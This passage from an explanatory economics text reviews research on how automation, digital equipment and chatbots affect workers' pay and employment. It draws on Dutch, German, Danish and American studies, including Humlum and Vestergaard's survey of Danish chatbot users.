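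Employment in the occupation rises by 30 per cent, total pay by 34 per cent and average pay by 3 per cent, but the original workers lose 7.6 per cent of their pay on average and none of them gains. A study of the whole occupation would find no displacement, and neither would a study of a firm that hired enough workers new to the occupation.

Together, the original workers lose $380,000 a year. If the newcomers would otherwise have earned less than $48,400 each, their total gains exceed this loss and the two groups combined are better off. But nothing in the labour market transfers those gains to the original workers.

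### Workers at Dutch firms that automated

Kogan and colleagues could not see which employers adopted a technology. Dutch firms report what they spend on automation, so Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, used sudden jumps in that spending to identify when a firm automated. Hellsten and colleagues used a similar method in Denmark. The Dutch data run from 2000 to 2016 and cover every private industry except finance. According to Gizmodo's *The Trickle-Down Disaster of Automation*, an early version of the study included 36,490 companies and about 5 million workers.

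*Automatic Reaction*, by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that existing workers lost a total of 9 per cent of one year's earnings, a little under five weeks' pay, over the five years after their firm automated. Earlier versions of the paper put the loss at 8 and 10 per cent. Workers became more likely to leave the firm and spent fewer days in work. The 2019 version found little change in wage rates, so the loss came mainly from time without a job. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings.

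The average loss of five weeks' pay over five years is far below what Janssen and Mohrenweiser estimated for German machinists, but some workers could have lost much more. If nine in ten were unaffected, for example, the tenth lost 90 per cent of a year's pay. Bessen and colleagues found larger losses at small firms and among older workers and those with a mid-level education. The losses built up more gradually than after a mass layoff, and fewer people lost their jobs.

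Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found in *Firm-Level Automation* that firms that automated grew faster in revenue and employment than firms that did not. But the automating firms' employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated, so their faster growth is poor evidence that automation created the jobs. The growth also did not prevent losses among their existing workers.

The Dutch study also reveals little about particular skilled occupations. Genz, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?*, point out that its 2019 version had no information on workers' occupations. Their own study includes this information, and its results are more encouraging. They surveyed 2,032 German workplaces about their equipment and followed, for five years, about 173,000 people who had worked there in 2011.

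People whose employers invested in established digital equipment, such as computers and CNC machines, were employed for more days and earned more in total than people at firms that invested mainly in non-digital equipment. At firms that invested in newer technology, such as AI and 3D printing, pay grew faster, but total earnings did not clearly change. The gains were mostly at service firms, and IT experts benefited most.

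These gains went to people who remained at the adopting firms, which may have kept their best workers. The adopters also had better-qualified and better-paid staff to begin with, although Genz and colleagues adjusted for many such differences. Still, the type of technology probably matters, since workers in the Dutch data also lost nothing when their firms invested in computers instead of automation.

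### Danish professionals and chatbots

Workers can start using a language model without waiting for their employer to buy it, unlike computers or automation equipment. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations that included software developers, lawyers, accountants, journalists and teachers. The study linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

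Since ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' pay had changed no differently from that of non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users earned more than similar colleagues who did not use chatbots, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 per cent if not, but they had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

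Unchanged pay is puzzling if the reported time savings are real. Knowing how to use a chatbot is a general skill, so by Becker's reasoning a worker who learned it without help should be able to get a rise or a better offer elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may overestimate the time they save, or may accept the same pay because the work has become easier or more interesting. Most users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks.

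Employment was equally stable. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by less than 2 per cent relative to other workplaces, and these workplaces did not account for the fall in early-career jobs in Denmark. The survey missed anyone who had left the 11 occupations before mid-2024, so Humlum and Vestergaard used the registers to follow everyone who had worked in these occupations at the same workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. They found no change in these workers' hours either.

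These figures show no measurable displacement of skilled workers to offset, at the level of the firm or the individual. Like Battisti and colleagues' comparison of German firms, this comparison would miss a loss that affected both groups. But the 11 occupations together kept a steady share of about 20 per cent of all hours and pay in Denmark, and 99.5 per cent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

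The Danish results are compatible with small losses. In the American patent study, the average loss among existing workers from labour-augmenting technology was at most 1.7 per cent, and it took five years to build up. A loss of that size could go undetected in the Danish data. A larger loss among the best-paid workers could also be hard to see in an average across all workers.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard) first appeared in 2025. Its March 2026 update puts more emphasis on how work is changing, but its pay records still end in December 2024, before AI agents could finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The American payroll data are much more recent, and they show stable employment among experienced workers, which is reassuring. However, employment can hold steady while pay falls, as it did for some of the workers Kogan and colleagues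 followed.

### Growing demand, new tasks and better jobs

The strongest case for optimism is that technology raises demand for workers it does not directly affect. Kogan and colleagues found that industries with more patents of either type became more productive, and that pay rose for everyone in them. An increase of one standard deviation in an industry's exposure was associated with about 2.5 per cent more pay over five years. For many people this would outweigh the direct loss, but the two estimates use different measures of exposure and different comparisons, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable net effect. Workers whose own tasks were unaffected clearly did best, because they shared in the industry's growth without losing any of their skill.

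New tasks had also appeared in all 11 Danish occupations by the end of 2024. About 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new kinds of work where their employer promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 per cent where it did not. For example, lawyers wrote policies on AI use, and software developers adapted coding assistants to their projects. About a third of the new AI-related work consisted of reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

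These tasks made jobs broader, but not all of them made jobs deeper or better. Many teachers said their new task was detecting AI-written homework, and 10 per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work because of AI. People with new tasks had not received higher pay by the end of 2024.

Moving to another occupation brought more visible gains. By December 2024, chatbot users had moved more of their work into new occupations than non-users had, mostly into IT support and office work. The difference was equal to about 4 per cent of a full-time job. No such shift appeared among teachers or accountants, whose jobs require years of formal education. This fits the idea that AI helps people enter occupations for which they lack some of the expertise, as long as those occupations don't require a formal qualification.

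Chatbot users who changed occupation saw their pay grow 12 percentage points more over two years than that of other employed Danes. Only about 3 points of this came from moving into better-paid occupations. The comparison group is mostly people who stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because they have found better pay, whether or not they use a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard say these moves were too rare to raise the average pay of chatbot users. The new occupations were also somewhat more exposed to AI than the old ones, so the people who gained most from chatbots by 2024 may have more to lose as AI takes over more of the work.
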